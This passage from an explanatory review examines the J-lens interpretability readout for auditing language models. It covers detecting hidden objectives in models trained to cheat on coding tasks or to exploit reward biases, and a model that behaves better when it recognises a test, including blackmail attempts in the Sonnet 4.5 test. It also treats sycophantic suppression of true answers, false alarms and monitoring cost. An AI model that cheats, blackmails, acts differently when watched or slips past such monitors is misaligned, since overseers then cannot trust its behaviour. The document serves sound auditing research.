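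Anthropic's researchers compared three stages of this model with a version that had seen neither the documents nor the coding environments. They gave all four the same 40 ordinary coding prompts, such as a request for a function that checks credit-card numbers, and counted how often words like "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" were among the J-lens's top ten. When they made the reply begin with "I" and read the state at that token, the words appeared often in all three stages and almost never in the comparison model.

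The second model, from Marks and colleagues, learned that the systems scoring a model's answers during training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It exploits these biases and hides this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 at the start of its replies, even after the prompt "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or in the misbehaving model when the researchers used the logit lens.

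The comparison models show that the extra training put these words into the readouts. But training can leave a topic in a model's hidden states without giving the model a goal. In the cheating model, the suspicious words appeared after it was trained on the documents, before it had practised cheating. Nanda also warns that this kind of training tends to make a model represent the trained subject all the time, which might not happen in a model that became misaligned by accident. A useful further control would be a model trained on as much text about cheating or biased scoring that didn't act on it.

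The researchers also knew what they were looking for. In the second model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among more ordinary words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and an auditor who didn't know about the hidden objective might have overlooked them.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. In the blackmail test, removing test-related words from Sonnet 4.5's hidden states cut the share of runs in which its output called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. It also raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180.

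In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was not its only reason for behaving well. Nanda considers the result confounded, because the change may simply stop the model from writing that it is in a test, and what it writes affects how it reasons afterwards.

To measure such recognition more systematically, Anthropic's researchers reduced each readout to one number:

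$$s = \frac{\log p(\text{fictional}) + \log p(\text{simulation})}{2} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c}\log p(c)$$

Here $p$ is a token's probability under the J-lens and $c$ runs over 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The score is averaged over the middle layers. Subtracting the unrelated words removes changes that affect all words alike.

They compared this score with an NLA's labels at about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6. The NLA had flagged 198 of these as cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85), where guessing would give 50%. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score in all eleven sets of prompts, and the drop was statistically significant in eight.

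However, six of the sixteen evaluations the researchers examined didn't score above ordinary conversations with Claude. Flagged positions are also so rare that even a fairly accurate score would raise mostly false alarms. With an AUC of 85%, a threshold might catch three quarters of the flagged positions but also pick up a fifth of the others. It would then raise about 18,900 alarms, of which about 150 would be at positions the NLA had flagged.

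The score may not transfer well to other models either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether readouts taken just before a model's response predicted a marker in its output. Anthropic's readout had a median AUC of 53% across four benchmarks, barely better than guessing. A longer word list raised the median to 72%, but the AUC on one benchmark was still close to chance.

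### Answers that Minerva-7B doesn't give

Davide and Collovà used the J-lens to check whether Minerva-7B still represents the truth when it goes along with a falsehood. They presented a false version of each of 25 facts in five ways, for 125 prompts. The model answered 29 of them incorrectly, and the true answer was in the J-lens's top ten in late middle layers in 25 of those cases, compared with 21 for the logit lens.

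Most of the errors came from questions that took the falsehood for granted, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Minerva made 18 errors on these 25 questions, but at most four on any other set, where the questions stated the falsehood more openly.

Davide and Collovà conclude that the model knows the truth and suppresses it. But the phrase "capital of France" could put "Paris" in the readout by association, even if the model never detects the contradiction. The true answer ranked first in only five of the 25 cases. It would help to know how often a wrong but plausible answer, such as "Madrid", also reaches the top ten. Davide and Collovà ran a similar check on a trained probe, which wrongly reported a falsehood in four or five of 20 prompts that contained none, but they give no false-alarm rate for either lens.

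A second experiment compares each risky prompt with a nearly identical safe one. On 79 of 124 pairs, Minerva either complied with both prompts or refused both, so its answers didn't show whether it had detected the risk. For each prompt, Davide and Collovà subtracted the highest score among words of caution from the highest score among words of compliance. After correction for multiple tests, the readouts favoured caution significantly more on the risky prompts than on the safe ones for two of the twelve kinds of risk, sycophancy and confidentiality. Davide and Collovà did not intervene on these words, so what the readouts measured may not have influenced the answers.

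### Choosing the words beforehand

An auditor who reads enough lists will find something alarming in one of them. A transcript of 2,000 tokens, read at 30 layers, gives 60,000 readouts. If "fake" entered the top ten by chance in one readout out of 10,000, it would appear about six times, and an auditor would find many other words just as alarming.

A misleading word that appears by chance at one layer will often appear at the next, because a hidden state changes only gradually from layer to layer. Such a word can therefore seem credible under the instructions for Anthropic's automated investigator, which describe an idea as more credible if it appears at several layers or nearby positions.

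A fixed word list prevents the auditor from deciding afterwards which words count. The auditor should also fix the layer in advance. *U-Space*, for example, reads every model two thirds of the way through its layers. The text used to fit the lens can also influence which words appear, so *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how models represent danger, fits its lenses on general text kept separate from the safety prompts. It gives each version of a model its own lens, but also repeats the comparison with a shared one, which helps show whether a difference comes from the models or from their lenses. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes using J-lens readouts to compare how well different models, or compressed versions of one model, recognise danger. Differences in those readouts could also come from the lenses.

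A fixed word list still needs a baseline rate. Programmers use "fake" for harmless stand-ins in software tests, so an auditor should know how often the word appears in honest coding sessions before treating it as a sign of deception. The comparison models provided this baseline for the two models trained to misbehave, but the six Claude case studies have none.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted words related to falsity in J-lens readouts and found no sign that a model disbelieved the false facts in its prompt. When such words don't appear, the opposite control matters, because their absence is convincing only if they do appear when the model disbelieves a statement.

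Blind scoring limits the effect of the reader's expectations. Someone could mix readouts from suspicious and ordinary transcripts, remove the labels and ask a judge which ones indicate deception. Davide and Collovà did something similar to score Minerva's answers after their interventions. Two people rated the answers without knowing which direction had been removed, and agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer had been corrected. An automatic check for the right name had accepted some answers that were still false.

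### The cost of monitoring every token

A developer could also run a lens continuously while a model is in use. Reading the whole vocabulary at $K$ layers increases the model's arithmetic by a share of about

$$\frac{K(d+V)}{12\,L\,d}$$

where $d$ is the length of a hidden state, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $L$ the number of layers. For the GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, this comes to 17% per layer, and reading all 24 layers would take over four times as much arithmetic as running the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same formula gives only about 0.6% per layer.

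Checking a fixed list of words takes much less computation, with one inner product per word at each layer. In the same GPT-2 model, checking 1,000 words at five layers adds less than 2% to the arithmetic. In timed runs, even a list of 100 words slowed the model by about 1.2%, mostly because starting extra operations on the GPU takes a fixed amount of time.

The monitor should not convert the scores to probabilities over only the words on its list. Those probabilities always add up to 1, so some words on a list of violent words would get a high probability even when a user asks about the weather. With sensible scores, most of the work is likely to be reviewing the alarms.

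### When no warning words appear

The J-lens's developers recommend it for flagging transcripts for review, but don't consider a clean readout enough to show that a model is safe. A model can do well-practised work without readable words appearing in its hidden states, and training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until the same is true of it. A plan may also depend on a concept that has no single-token name.

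For the model that learned to cheat, the J-lens showed no sign of deception on non-coding prompts at any stage of training. An auditor who tested only those prompts would have missed the model's misbehavior on coding tasks.
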